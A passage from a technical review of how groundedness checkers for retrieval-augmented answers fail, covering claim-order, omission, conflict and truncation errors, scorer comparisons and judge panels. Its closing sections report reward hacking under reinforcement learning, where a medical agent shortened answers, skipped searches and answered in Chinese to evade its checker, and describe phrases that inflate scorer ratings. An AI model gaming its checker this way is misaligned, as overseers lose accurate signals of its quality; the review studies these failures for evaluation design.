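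$$\text{DoveScore} = \alpha\, S_E\, S_{EO} + (1-\alpha)\, S_D$$

where $S_E$ and $S_D$ are the support rates for events and descriptions, $\alpha$ is the share of claims that are events, and $S_{EO}$ is the share of event pairs in the right order. The answer about Ms Reyes has two supported events in the wrong order, so $S_{EO}$ is 0 and the answer scores 0.

With GPT-4o-mini, DoveScore averaged 65.25 on MontageLie, compared with 50.45 for FActScore. It scored much higher than other methods that split the text, but only one point higher than the same model did when reading the text whole. On the extreme items, DoveScore did slightly worse than the whole-text judge, at 57.87 against 58.57. DoveScore's main advantage is showing whether the facts or the order caused a low score.

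The formula also gives every reversed pair the same weight. If one pair out of 45 is reversed, $S_{EO}$ is still 0.98, even if the order of that pair shows who started a fight. A developer who cares about blame or cause could flag any reversed pair for review.

Some false connections don't involve order. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) gives the example of a sentence claiming that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true descriptions, so DoveScore wouldn't compare their order. The splitter should make each connection stated with "because" or "therefore" a separate claim, so that the scorer has to look for evidence of it.

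### Facts about different people under one name

Chiang and Lee mainly study the Dick Hanley problem. They collected 500 names from Wikipedia, each shared by several people (4.6 on average), retrieved five passages per name and asked language models for a biography. The passages came with page titles, which sometimes included a label such as "(Swimmer)" that could help the models tell the people apart.

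Chiang and Lee's corrected metric, D-FActScore, works in three steps:

1. Group the claims that a reader would take to be about the same person.
2. Find the one Wikipedia page that best matches each group.
3. Check every claim in the group against that page only.

Human annotators applied both metrics to 100 biographies from each of three models.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would count | People the facts came from |
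|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu-v2-13b-dpo | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Llama ranks above Tulu on FActScore and below it on D-FActScore. According to Chiang and Lee, Llama copied more sentences from the passages, which raised its FActScore, but Tulu was better at distinguishing between people. Copying can therefore introduce an error when the sentences come from different pages.

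An automatic version of D-FActScore ranked the three models in the same order as human annotators did, but missed some of the cases where a model mixed people up. For Llama, the gap between FActScore and D-FActScore was 16.4 points with human annotators and 8.9 with the automatic version. The models are from 2023, and newer ones may mix people up less often, but FActScore would miss these errors with any model.

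A company's documents can cause this error too, when two products share a name or a policy has two editions. Computing D-FActScore requires knowing which documents are about the same thing. Wikipedia has a separate page for each person, but most document collections aren't organized this way, and Chiang and Lee expect the matching to be harder there. A developer could start by labelling each passage with its product and version, then flag answers whose claims about one product rely on passages with different labels.

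### Missing conditions

Deleting a supported claim from a fully supported answer leaves its support rate at 1. Even a perfect scorer therefore gives "You can exchange yours" the same score as "You can exchange yours, but you'll lose the warranty".

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested how well language-model judges notice omissions in notes of medical consultations. They made 500 pairs of notes, with each pair identical except for an error in one note. In 298 pairs the error was a missing fact, and in the rest it was an added or altered one. The judge saw the transcript of the consultation and scored each note. They measured how often the judge gave the flawed note the lower score, counting ties as half, so guessing gives 0.5.

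Eight judge designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts and 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. A yes-or-no judge that checked only whether the transcript supported the note scored exactly 0.500 on omissions, as expected from the arithmetic. Telling judges to look for missing information helped a little when they could compare two notes. But in practice a judge sees one note, and the best of the designs that score notes flagged only 8.3% of notes with omissions, compared with 6.5% of sound notes.

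*AbsenceBench* (2025) found a similar weakness outside medicine, which it attributes to models having nothing to attend to where text is missing. Models did much better when placeholders marked the gaps. An auditor can't add placeholders without already knowing what is missing, but can give the judge specific things to look for.

Fox and colleagues did this by having a model list the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, then check the note for each one. This method flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the sound ones. A single long prompt with the same procedure flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, and cost about a tenth as much for a single note. That prompt ran with a reasoning budget. Without one, it scored 0.549 on the paired test, so the instruction to make a list may only help a model that has a reasoning budget to write it in.

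Catching a third of omissions is still a poor result, and omissions are harder to judge in RAG because a good answer leaves out most of the retrieved text, while a medical note should record most of what matters in a consultation. A RAG checker's list of required content should include only things that would change what this customer does, such as deadlines, costs and exceptions. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026), a benchmark of misleading news previews, uses a similar filter, keeping stories whose previews need an answer to a question like "Why did this happen?" and dropping simple announcements.

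*Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) describes two ways to look for omissions automatically. One generates questions from the source texts, answers them once from the texts and once from the output, and compares the answers. The other asks a language model directly what is missing from the output. Fox and colleagues' results are a reason to test the direct method on known omissions before relying on it.

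Omissions also occur in RAG without anyone deliberately introducing them. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) used expert evaluators and found that retrieval made answers less complete. GPT-4o's completeness fell from 65.3% without retrieval to 60.6% where a retrieved passage supported a statement but the model didn't cite it.

### Choosing the convenient passage

Suppose the search component returns an old page that allows refunds on opened items and a current page that prohibits them. The answer "Yes, we refund opened items" gets a perfect score, because the checker keeps each claim's highest score across the pages and the old page supports this one. Joining the pages into one premise doesn't help, because entailment isn't a useful test when the premise contradicts itself.

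Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, keep the separate verdicts instead. A language model labels every claim against every document as supported, contradicted or irrelevant. One score is the share of claims with at least one document on each side. The other averages

$$\frac{|D^-|}{|D^+|+|D^-|}$$

over the claims, where $D^+$ and $D^-$ are the sets of documents that support and contradict a claim. Lower is better for both. In their example, all six claims in an answer have a supporting document, so FActScore would give it 1.0, but four of them also have a contradicting one, so the first score is 0.67.

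To test the labels, Liu and colleagues assembled 2,293 claims with documents that either did or didn't conflict. Gemini-3.5-Flash classified 93.5% of them correctly. They examined 50 of the errors by hand and found that 28 came from wrong or outdated reference labels.

They then asked three models to write reports from passages known to conflict. In the reports by GPT-5.4-Mini, 51% of claims had evidence both for and against them. Detailed instructions to hedge and acknowledge disagreement reduced this only to 50%, and for Qwen3-32B they raised it from 54% to 56%. The metric may be part of the problem, because a balanced sentence such as "One study found a benefit and another found none" can be split into two claims, each of which has evidence against it. Liu and colleagues suggest merging related statements before scoring.

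Labelling every claim against every document is slow, but many groundedness checkers already score all these pairs and then keep only the highest score. If the scorer is an NLI model, a developer could count contradictions with almost no extra computation. A scorer that outputs only "supported" or "unsupported" can't do this, because it doesn't distinguish contradiction from irrelevance. ConflictScore also gives every document equal weight, but the shop's customer needs only the current rule, not a balanced account of both refund pages.

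An answer that lists only the arguments in favor is also one-sided, even if none of its claims is contradicted. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) count an answer to a debate question as one-sided unless it contains at least one statement for and one against. They tested "deep research" systems, which search the web repeatedly and write long reports with citations, and found that 54.7% of GPT-5's answers were one-sided, as were 63.1% of YouChat's and 94.8% of Copilot's. The measure is crude, since an answer can pass by including one token objection and can fail for accurately reporting that all the evidence points one way.

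Sometimes the retrieved passages are themselves one-sided. In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) supplemented a collection with accurate documents that argued for only one side, and the answers of all four models they tested shifted toward that side. An answer that faithfully repeats such passages can score well on Ragas. Their remedy is to select passages from both sides before the model writes its answer.

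### Truncated evidence and badly split claims

A checker can also make evidence one-sided by cutting passages to fit its scorer. Faujdar and Kadvani's checker, for example, kept only the first 800 characters. If the cut falls after the first sentence of the refund passage, the scorer receives only "Items returned unopened are refunded within 14 days."

| Answer | Full passage | Truncated passage |
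|---|---|---|
| Good: "We don't refund opened items, but you can exchange yours." | 2/2 | 0/2 |
| Copied: "Items returned unopened are refunded within 14 days." | 1/1 | 1/1 |
| False: "We refund opened items within 14 days." | Contradicted | Neutral |

The good answer now fails and the copied one still passes. The false answer also passes if the checker uses the weak rule, which accepts anything the evidence doesn't contradict. Truncation can make a false answer pass even the strict rule. If a page begins "Opened items can be exchanged" and ends "This does not apply to headphones", and it is cut off before the last sentence, the remaining text appears to support exchanging headphones.

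A tester can put the sentence that supports or contradicts a claim at the beginning, middle and end of a long passage, and score the claim each time. If the verdict changes with position, the scorer is probably losing text or handling long input badly.

Bad splitting can distort the claim in the same way. "Opened items are refunded only if they arrived faulty" might be split into "Opened items are refunded" and "The items arrived faulty", so a correct sentence fails. *Reasoning-CV* (2025) notes that the overall verdict can be wrong after a bad split even if every part is labeled correctly. Splitting too little causes the opposite error. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that its verifier tended to accept statements with several parts when the evidence supported only some of them.

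In *The Warrant Gap*, Dey and Collomosse (2026) tested a rigid way of splitting claims, which checks who, what, when, where, why and how separately. With Gemma2-9B on the fact-checking dataset FEVER, splitting reduced accuracy from 88.7% to 61.1%. Having the model check the extracted evidence against the full claim again raised it to 78.7%. Splitting reduced accuracy in ten of their twelve combinations of model and dataset, and this extra step recovered about half of the loss.

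More flexible splitting seems to do less damage. *VetScore* (2026), which describes a checker for long answers to veterinary questions, found problems in 11 of the 120 split segments it inspected, most of them minor. Correcting them changed the average score by only 0.006 over the whole sample. That is reassuring for comparing systems, but one bad split can still decide whether a short answer passes. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting helps when each part has its own matching evidence and reliable labels, but can do harm otherwise.

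### Whole-answer checks and lists of required content

Alongside the claim scores, a second check that compares the whole answer with all the passages could catch some of these faults. Detecting the others requires a list of what a satisfactory answer must contain.

| Fault | Could a whole-answer check catch it? | Is a list of required content needed? |
|---|---|---|
| False order or false cause | Yes, if the passages give the order or cause | No |
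| Facts about different people merged | Yes, if the passages identify each person | No |
| Missing condition that makes the claim false | Yes | No |
| Missing drawback, claim still true | No | Yes |
| Claim that another retrieved passage contradicts | Yes, if the judge reports conflicts | No |
| Arguments from one side only | Only if the judge must look for both sides | Yes, to say which points matter |
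| Evidence missing from the retrieved or truncated text | No | Yes, and from another source |

In the headphones case, someone who knows the returns policy has to write the list, or a model has to write it from the complete page. If a model writes it from the truncated page, the list will omit the headphones exception too, and the wrong answer will pass both checks.

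## Choosing between an entailment classifier, a trained scorer and a language-model judge

Whatever other checks a developer adds, the scorer still decides whether each claim has support. There are three kinds of scorer. An *entailment classifier* is an ordinary NLI model. A *trained scorer*, such as MiniCheck or AlignScore, has had further training in checking text against a source. A *language-model judge* is a general model, such as GPT-6 Astra, prompted to judge whether the passage supports the claim. The three differ far more in price than in benchmark accuracy, and they tend to pass different bad answers.

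### Training, input length and cost

Faujdar and Kadvani tested a classifier with 184 million parameters, trained on labelled pairs from MNLI, FEVER and ANLI. It is configured for up to 512 tokens. On summaries, its area under the ROC curve rose from 0.507 with 400 characters of source text to 0.629 with 1,600, then fell to 0.577 with 3,200, which usually exceeded the token limit. The model still ran without an error message, so a developer could easily miss the problem.

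Some trained scorers have similar limits. One version of MiniCheck reads documents in chunks of about 500 tokens. When Godbole and Jia imposed the same chunk size on a larger MiniCheck model that can read much more at once, it labelled claims as supported 6% less often on long documents. It caught more unsupported claims but also rejected more supported ones, especially those that drew on parts of a document that were far apart.

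In 2026 several companies released *decision models*, which fall between a trained scorer and a judge. They can answer any closed question, as a judge can, but they return a label and a probability instead of text. One is Jev, which DeepEval uses in one of its modes. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared it with GPT-6 Astra. Checking a thousand claims cost about $0.05 with Jev and $8.93 with Astra.

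Suppose the shop answers 10,000 questions a day, with five claims in each answer. At those prices, Jev would cost about $2.40 a day and Astra about $450. Faujdar and Kadvani's classifier is free to use and made 3.9 checks per second on a laptop. At that speed, it would need about three and a half hours to check a day's answers, or three days if it had to compare each claim with twenty chunks of text.

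### Accuracy on LLM-AggreFact

Many current comparisons use LLM-AggreFact, a collection of eleven datasets in which people labelled claims as supported or unsupported by a document. The claims come from summaries of news and meetings, Wikipedia articles, and answers by language models, including RAG answers. The main score is balanced accuracy, averaged over the datasets.

Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, give the top of the public leaderboard as of 15 November 2026, alongside the system that their company sells. Here are the averages and three of the eleven datasets:

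| System | Average | News summaries (AggreFact-CNN) | RAG answers (RAGTruth) | Expert questions (ExpertQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 79.5 | 76.5 | 87.8 | 60.0 |
| nimble-v4-max | 79.5 | 67.6 | 90.5 | 60.4 |
| Clef | 79.0 | 67.3 | 87.3 | 59.0 |
| Decider v1.2 | 78.7 | 65.5 | 89.0 | 60.6 |
| Jev 1.13.0 | 78.7 | 67.2 | 87.0 | 59.9 |
| d1-ultra | 78.5 | 63.9 | 89.2 | 60.2 |

GauntletScore combines three models, and the other five systems are decision models. Their average scores are too close to rank them, since the 95% interval for GauntletScore alone is about two points wide. Scores differ far more between datasets than between systems. All six systems score close to 90 on RAGTruth and about 60 on ExpertQA, where guessing gives 50.

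Scores from different samples aren't comparable either. Jev scores 78.7 in this table but 73.3 in Do Rosario and Atef's test, which used 495 claims from the benchmark's development data. GPT-6 Astra scored 73.8 on the same 495 claims, about level with Jev, but would seem five points behind if compared with Jev's score in the table. Do Rosario and Atef work for a company that sells RAG products, but they have released their predictions for others to check.

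A smaller model trained for the task can also outperform a language-model judge. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward models, which score a language model's outputs during training, are worse than dedicated metrics at checking factuality. Gehrmann prompted several language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to judge whether articles supported 7,793 summaries from SEAHORSE, a multilingual dataset. They did better than an NLI model but worse than a model trained on SEAHORSE's own labels. The trained model's advantage may not extend to a company's documents, because its training data had the same kind of summaries and the same annotation scheme as the test.

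In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, a dedicated model also did better than a judge. As the researchers added factual errors to answers, scores from a pipeline with an NLI classifier tracked the number of errors more closely than a judge's scores did. But the judges included small open models from the Gemma 3 family, so the result is weak evidence about how a judge like Astra would perform.

### Equal accuracy with different errors

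Jev and Astra had similar accuracy but made different mistakes. Jev passed 46 of the 198 unsupported claims (23%) and Astra passed 28 (14%). However, Astra wrongly rejected 25 more of the 297 supported claims than Jev did, so Jev made seven fewer errors overall. Giving Astra a larger reasoning budget barely changed its results, but the prompt told it not to write out any reasoning.

Hobbs and Hinson found the same pattern on 2,992 claims. Their system combines two decision models and a general-purpose frontier model, none of which they name.

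| Scorer | Supported claims kept | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision model A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7 |
| Decision model B | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8 |
| General model as judge | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6 |
| All three combined | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0 |

How common unsupported claims are partly determines which errors matter more. In RAGTruth, only 8% of the 16,371 claims are unsupported. The combined system scores two points higher there than decision model A because it catches about 150 more unsupported claims, but it also rejects about 1,180 more supported ones. That is about eight extra false alarms for each extra error caught, which could be worthwhile for medical advice. A shop that withholds an answer whenever a claim fails would probably prefer decision model A.

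Two scorers with similar accuracy can also disagree about which claims are wrong. Godbole and Jia compared GPT-4-turbo with a 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck model, whose average accuracies were 76.2% and 77.4%. On five of fourteen datasets, fewer than half of the claims flagged by either model were flagged by both. A developer who reads only the claims flagged by one scorer may therefore misjudge what is going wrong.

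### The conflicting-knowledge test

A language-model judge has learned many facts in training, and it may use them when it should be checking only the passage. Ramprasad and Wallace tested GPT-4o-mini for this with ConflictBank, a dataset of claims from Wikipedia. Each claim has a false version, and each false version has a reference document altered to support it. This gives four combinations:

| Reference document | Summary | Correct verdict |
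|---|---|---|
| Original | True | Supported |
| Original | False | Unsupported |
| Altered | False | Supported |
| Altered | True | Unsupported |

A judge that used only the reference would separate supported from unsupported summaries equally well in both halves of the table. GPT-4o-mini separated them less clearly when the reference was altered. It scored the unsupported summary above the supported one in 0.2% of cases with the original references and in about 3% with the altered ones.

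The 3% figure includes only reversed rankings. A checker with a pass mark can fail more often, because an unsupported summary can score below the supported one and still pass.

This matters for RAG because developers often use it where a model's training is out of date or doesn't apply. Suppose a shop famous for refunding everything stopped doing so last month. A judge might pass "We refund opened items" because the old policy was in its training data, although the new policy page rules it out. Private documents may cause fewer conflicts because the model wasn't trained on them, but an internal report can still contradict published figures. On disputed subjects, the judge may favor whichever side was more common in its training data.

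### Newer judges with altered references

GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and some later judges do much better on a similar test. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had thirteen models grade answers to factual questions against a reference answer. They then replaced the reference with a wrong answer, either a random one of the same type or a plausible one. The judges had to mark an answer correct if it matched the reference they were given, even a wrong one, so guessing would score 50%.

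The drops were largest on SciQ, a set of science questions:

| Judge | Original reference | Random replacement | Original reference | Plausible replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 99.1% | 77.1% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 91.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen-3-30B with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% | 99.2% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 99.4% | 98.1% |

There are two "original" columns because the two tests used different sets of questions. Judges often rejected an answer that matched the replaced reference, so a judge used as a RAG checker might also reject correct answers based on surprising documents.

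Lee and colleagues conclude that strong judges remain vulnerable, but their figures for GPT-5 show only small drops. Reasoning models may be less vulnerable, although asking an ordinary model to reason isn't a reliable substitute. In their tests, telling GPT-4o more firmly to follow the reference reduced its drop on SciQ with random replacements from 48.7 to 34.1 points, but asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2 points.

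The drops were also small for questions whose answers change quickly, probably because training ties models less strongly to a particular answer. A judge may therefore be more reliable when checking an answer against a new price list than against a document that contradicts a textbook. However, these tests used short reference answers, whereas retrieved passages give a judge more text to rely on.

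*Task Matters* (2025) warns that stronger models may make the problem worse, because GPT-5.2 showed the steepest decline in some of the paper's tests of conflicting knowledge. Its direct evidence about judging is weaker, since it comes from reading cases where GPT-4o and human annotators disagreed. Because the results are mixed, developers should test the judge they intend to use. They can change one well-known fact in a passage, write one answer that matches the changed passage and one that matches the original, and see whether the judge passes only the first.

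### Why benchmark accuracy doesn't carry over to selected answers

A benchmark measures how often a scorer is right about the answers in that benchmark. But a system that produces many drafts and keeps the highest-scoring one will tend to pick drafts that the scorer overrates, even if such drafts are rare.

Suppose a scorer gives full marks to any answer containing a certain phrase, and one draft in a thousand contains it. LLM-AggreFact's test set has 29,320 claims, so about 29 would contain the phrase at that rate. Even if the scorer got all of them wrong, its plain accuracy would fall by only 0.1 percentage points. But a system that chose the best of 1,000 drafts would have a 63% chance of finding at least one with the phrase:

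$$1-(1-0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

MiniCheck can match GPT-4 on a benchmark and still give a nearly perfect score to the phrase "the document discusses". Someone who already knew the phrase would need only one draft to get such a score. Hobbs and Hinson, and Do Rosario and Atef, took their claims from the benchmark, so their accuracy figures don't show how the newer models handle phrases like this.

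A detector can also score well because of a pattern specific to the dataset. Faujdar and Kadvani tested their detectors on HaluEval, for which ChatGPT wrote plausible false answers. These answers shared more words with the source than the correct ones did. A detector that only measured shared words, and counted them as a sign of error, had an area under the curve of 0.817 on question answering, compared with 0.795 for the NLI classifier. On the refund example, that detector would give a direct quotation from the policy the highest error score.

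*What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (2026) found a similar mismatch between accuracy and behaviour when scores were used as a training reward. One scorer used a model that had reached 81.2% accuracy on NLI in earlier work, and another scorer reached 84.1%. Only the first stopped giving a useful signal during training, which the three-point difference would not have predicted.

### Bad answers that each kind of scorer passes

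Godbole and Jia tested three MiniCheck models and two GPT models on claims that shared many words with the source, and found that copied wording can mislead judges as well as trained scorers. On summaries and long answers, the scorers caught only about half of the unsupported ones. The table combines that result with the tests in earlier sections.

| Answer | Entailment classifier | Trained scorer | Language-model judge |
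|---|---|---|---|
| Source wording with a small false change | Often passes | Often passes | Often passed with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-turbo |
| Unsupported claim plus "the document discusses" | Score rises | Score rises | Little change with GPT-4o-mini |
| Well-known fact that the passage contradicts | Not tested | Not tested | Sometimes favored by GPT-4o-mini |
| True events in a false order | Usually passes | Usually passes | Caught somewhat more often when read whole |
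| Copied or generic answer | Passes | Passes | Passes if asked only about support |

Performance on the kind of case in the first row may be improving. In AggreFact-CNN, each claim is a whole news summary, and many of the unsupported summaries are mostly right with one wrong detail. Hobbs and Hinson's two decision models caught only 21 and 19 of the 57 unsupported summaries, but their general-purpose judge reached a balanced accuracy of 75.0 on a sample of this dataset. Their combined system caught 33, often because it checked the summary one sentence at a time.

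### When a panel of scorers helps

If scorers made independent errors, a majority vote would soon become very reliable. Their errors aren't independent, and Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much difference this makes. Nine language models from seven families labelled pairs from three NLI datasets, and the correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

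$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. On the MNLI pairs the correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 2.18 independent ones. At that correlation, no number of judges could be worth more than 2.6.

| Dataset | Panel of nine | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% |
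| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% |

All nine judges were wrong on the same 5.1% of the MNLI pairs, when independent errors would have produced almost no such overlap. Some of these pairs may have disputed labels, because Kohli deliberately included many on which people disagreed. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar result on other data, where ten open-weight judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. Using different model families, prompts or training seeds didn't remove the shared errors.

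In Gehrmann's experiment, two stronger models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed on 89% of the summaries, but every judge was right on only 70% to 74%. The two models' errors must therefore have coincided on at least a fifth of the summaries, compared with about 8% if their errors were independent.

Hobbs and Hinson's panel also did little better than its best member. On the full test set, it beat the two decision models by 1.7 and 2.2 points, but its 0.4-point lead over the general-purpose judge was well within the margin of error.

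A panel is more useful when its members have different known weaknesses. Adding the same phrases to answers raised their scores from SummaC, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck, so a panel of those four would probably pass such an answer. Adding a judge like GPT-4o-mini, whose scores hardly changed with the phrases, could catch it, but only if the panel's rule lets one member block an answer, because the other four would outvote the judge under majority rule.

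If every scorer must accept a claim, any one of them can reject it. If a claim had to pass both Jev and Astra, at most 14% of the unsupported claims in Do Rosario and Atef's sample would get through, and about 3% if the errors were independent. However, a supported claim would fail if either model wrongly rejected it.

Do Rosario and Atef tried a cheaper combination, in which Astra checked only the claims on which Jev had low confidence. This cost $2.92 per thousand claims and matched Astra's accuracy, but it passed 19% of unsupported claims, compared with 14% for Astra alone. Sending a similar share of claims to Astra at random worked just as well, so Jev's confidence did not help identify which claims needed a second check. To catch more unsupported claims, a developer would have to send Astra the claims that Jev accepts. This would save little money, because most claims in ordinary traffic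 are supported.

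## Using a groundedness score as a training reward

When a system picks the highest-scoring of many drafts, a scorer's mistake affects only which draft it picks. Training a model on the score can teach it to write the kinds of answers that the scorer overrates.

In reinforcement learning, the model answers each question several times, a *reward* function scores the answers, and an update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Several of the studies below use GRPO, which compares each answer's reward with the average for the same question. The update depends only on the score, so if one answer in a group of eight scores highest because it copies a passage, copying becomes more likely, and later groups contain more copied answers to reinforce.

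### How a small difference in score grows

Developers usually add a *KL penalty*, which charges the model for moving away from the probabilities of the model that training started from. In theory, the ideal outcome of training with this penalty is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting model's probability of writing answer $y$, $r(y)$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty.

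Suppose the starting model copies a sentence from the refund page once for every ten times it writes the good answer. A scorer that reacts to shared wording gives the copy 0.95 and the good answer 0.85. With $\beta = 0.05$, training multiplies the ratio of copies to good answers by $e^{0.1/0.05} \approx 7.4$, so the model writes about seven copies for every ten good answers. With $\beta = 0.02$, the factor is 148, and the model writes about fifteen copies for each good answer. Real training usually stops short of these ratios, but it pushes the model in the same direction.

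### An entailment reward for summaries

In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) warned that a reward based only on entailment could lead to summaries that copy the source or contain little information. They tested such a reward on XSum, where a model writes a one-sentence summary of a BBC article, and used the 11-billion-parameter NLI model from *TRUE* as the scorer.

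As a countermeasure, they started from a model already trained to summarise and added a KL penalty with weight $\alpha$:

$$r = (1-\alpha)\log P(\text{entailed}) + \alpha \log\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

$\pi$ is the model in training. Because this reward is a logarithm, training would ideally multiply each summary's starting probability by a power of its entailment probability, the ninth power for $\alpha = 0.1$ and the fourth for $\alpha = 0.2$. In the refund example, the copy's probability relative to the good answer's would grow by a factor of 2.7 for $\alpha = 0.1$ or 1.6 for $\alpha = 0.2$, so the reward favors the copy fairly weakly.

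These are the results for the largest model. (The two trained versions also used different sampling temperatures.)

| Measure | Before | Trained, $\alpha = 0.2$ | Trained, $\alpha = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries the scorer accepts | 63.9% | 83.2% | 94.7% |
| Human judgements of "supported" | 27.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% |
| Human judgements of "salient" | 61.6% | 70.6% | 78.0% |
| Coverage | 68.9% | 72.1% | 75.0% |
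| Density | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Average length in tokens | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |

With the weaker penalty, both predicted changes occurred but were small. Summaries became 18% shorter, and coverage rose by six points. On Ladhak and colleagues' control curve for headlines, a six-point rise in coverage corresponds to a rise of three or four points in faithfulness. Human judgements of support rose by 29 points, so copying probably explains little of the improvement.

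Roit and colleagues also read 60 summaries whose verdict had changed during training, nearly always from unsupported to supported. In 27 cases the model had dropped a detail, and in 13 it had used a broader description, such as "returned to Earth" instead of "landed in Florida". These changes make a claim easier to support by weakening it. Most readers wouldn't miss the landing site, but another summary stopped mentioning that two arrests were on suspicion of manslaughter.

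The same countermeasure failed with a smaller model. At $\alpha = 0.2$, a model with 220 million parameters learned to write summaries about half as long as the references, while summaries from the models with 770 million and 11 billion parameters barely changed in length. Roit and colleagues suggest that a larger starting model gives a lower probability to uninformative summaries, so the penalty deters them more. A penalty that works on one model may therefore fail on another.

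### Four checkers for a medical agent

Longer answers give a model more room to exploit a reward. In *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, researchers trained a RAG agent to search medical texts and answer patients' questions. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters, and they trained it with each of four checkers in turn:

| Checker | How it splits the answer | How it labels claims |
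|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Sentences | Label probabilities from Meditron-3-8B, a medical language model |
| Classifier | Sentences | PubMedBERT, trained on clinical NLI |
| Hybrid | GPT-4o-mini | Label probabilities from Meditron-3-8B |
| GPT | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini, with a prompt that discourages neutral labels |

The reward was

$$R = r_{\text{base}}\,(1+\phi) + P \qquad\qquad \phi = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k\, p_k$$

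For each of the $K$ claims, $s_k$ is 1 for entailment, 0 for neutral and −1.5 for contradiction, and $p_k$ is the checker's confidence. $P$ is a penalty of 0.5 for a missing answer tag or 0.3 for an answer under 50 characters. The base reward $r_{\text{base}}$ is weighted 58% on exact match with a reference answer, 25% on word overlap with it and 17% on length. Answers of 80 characters or more get full marks for length.

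The researchers multiplied the base reward by the groundedness score so that support couldn't make up for a wrong answer. But free-text answers will almost never match a long reference exactly, and word overlap in their tests was only about 0.2. A typical base reward is therefore about 0.22, of which 0.17 comes from length, so most of it doesn't measure correctness.

The generic refund answer has 51 characters, just enough to avoid the penalty. If the checker labelled it entailed with full confidence, it would earn a reward of 0.25 despite sharing no words with the reference. A typical full-length answer earns 0.43 if the checker labels every claim entailed, but 0.22 if it labels them all neutral. A model therefore earns more by leaving out details that may lack support.

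### A sequence of shortcuts

With the GPT checker as the reward, the model learned one shortcut after another. Each row below adds a countermeasure to those in the rows above.

| Added to the reward or set-up | What it fixed | What the model then did |
|---|---|---|
| GPT checker only | | Answers shrank from 394 to 130 characters |
| Penalty for very short answers | Length rose to 216 characters | 98% of samples made no search |
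| Bonus of 0.1 for searching | 96.6% of samples searched | Answers shrank to 141 characters |
| Limits on searches, checks and turns, by difficulty | Mean reference similarity rose slightly | 64.4% of answers were in Chinese |
| Instruction to respond in English | Answers were in English | No further shortcut reported |

Shorter answers contain fewer claims that the checker might mark as contradicted. Avoiding searches probably helped because a passage that the model never retrieves can't contradict its answer. Answering in Chinese helped because the checker, which had an English prompt, was less likely to find contradictions in Chinese answers.

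The final version had a support rate of 100%. Its average BERTScore, which measures how close an answer is in meaning to a physician's reference answer, was 0.601. A model trained with the classifier scored 0.600 without these repairs.

### A checker that gives no signal

The likelihood checker failed in the opposite way. It labelled over 97% of claims neutral, so $\phi$ was almost always 0 and nearly every answer kept its base reward. GRPO learns from differences in reward between answers to the same question, and the checker added almost none.

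Part of this came from a pipeline error that cut the retrieved evidence off at 256 tokens. Raising the limit to 768 increased the support rate from 0% to 35.7%. Splitting the answers with GPT-4o-mini added only 1.8 points. Replacing the scorer as well raised the rate to between 65.6% and 77.5%. Without any of these fixes, the classifier still gave a useful mix of labels on the same claim-evidence pairs, so the researchers mainly blame the use of label probabilities.

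A developer can check for this problem before training by running the checker on a few hundred of the model's own answers, several per question, and counting how many get each label. If nearly all the labels are the same, or the scores hardly differ between answers to the same question, the model will have little to learn from the reward.

### How far to trust the medical results

The changes in behaviour are the strongest evidence, because counting characters, searches or Chinese answers doesn't require a groundedness scorer, and the changes are too large to be noise. But the researchers trained each configuration only once, so the results show that these shortcuts can occur but don't establish how often.

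Their further claim, that a moderate checker trains a better model than a strong one, has much weaker support. It rests mainly on a BERTScore difference of 0.009, with 0.600 for the model trained with the classifier and 0.591 for the one trained with the GPT checker. The model trained with the likelihood checker, which contributed nothing to the reward, scored 0.599. Another run kept the checker's feedback but removed its effect on the reward. This should be nearly equivalent to the likelihood checker run, but the model scored 0.576. The feedback differed between those two runs, but the gap suggests that similar runs can vary by more than 0.009.

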